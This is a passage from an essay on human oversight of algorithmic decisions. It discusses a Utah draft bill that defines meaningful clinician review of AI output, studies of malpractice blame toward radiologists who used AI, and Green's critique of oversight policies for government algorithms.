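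Neither phrase settles how much review is meaningful. A draft bill in Utah is more specific, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A licensed clinician would have to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five arrangements that would not count:

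- spot checks on some of the cases
- review that comes only once the patient has already received the output
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- a veto, where the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing
- review by a clinician whose caseload, time or information doesn't allow a proper judgement of each output.

By this definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review. The later stages would still be allowed, because the draft permits systems to act before a clinician's review if they operate under an agreement with the state, as Nolla does. But whoever controls such a system, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice, just as a health care provider can.

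The threat of a lawsuit can also influence how clinicians use AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Without AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% when an AI had flagged the bleeding, but fell to 49% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Recording a clinician's first opinion may therefore protect the clinician as well as help the hospital learn more about the AI.

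### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and objected to them on two grounds. First, people often can't do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they can answer any concern by saying that a person has the final say. If something then goes wrong, a frontline worker takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the system.

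Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and approve the plan.

The first objection overgeneralises about people. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm they overruled, but hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and child-protection teams in Colorado probably did better with a score they were free to ignore. These differences support Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have predicted from job titles which group would do well.

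Legislators can also write better rules. The Utah draft excludes several kinds of token review, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give overseers the time, skills and incentives they need. Such rules still need enforcement, since an inspector can't tell from a signature whether a clinician had enough time. Even with better oversight, Green's question about whether the system should exist remains open.

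It seems better to keep the duty to oversee algorithms but stop treating it as a defence of the system. Without the duty, public bodies could still buy poor algorithms, and the people affected might have nobody to appeal to. Suppose a benefits agency's model wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 claims, and reviewers correct five of those refusals. The review helps those five claimants, but the agency still refuses 45 people money they are owed, and should repair the model or stop using it.
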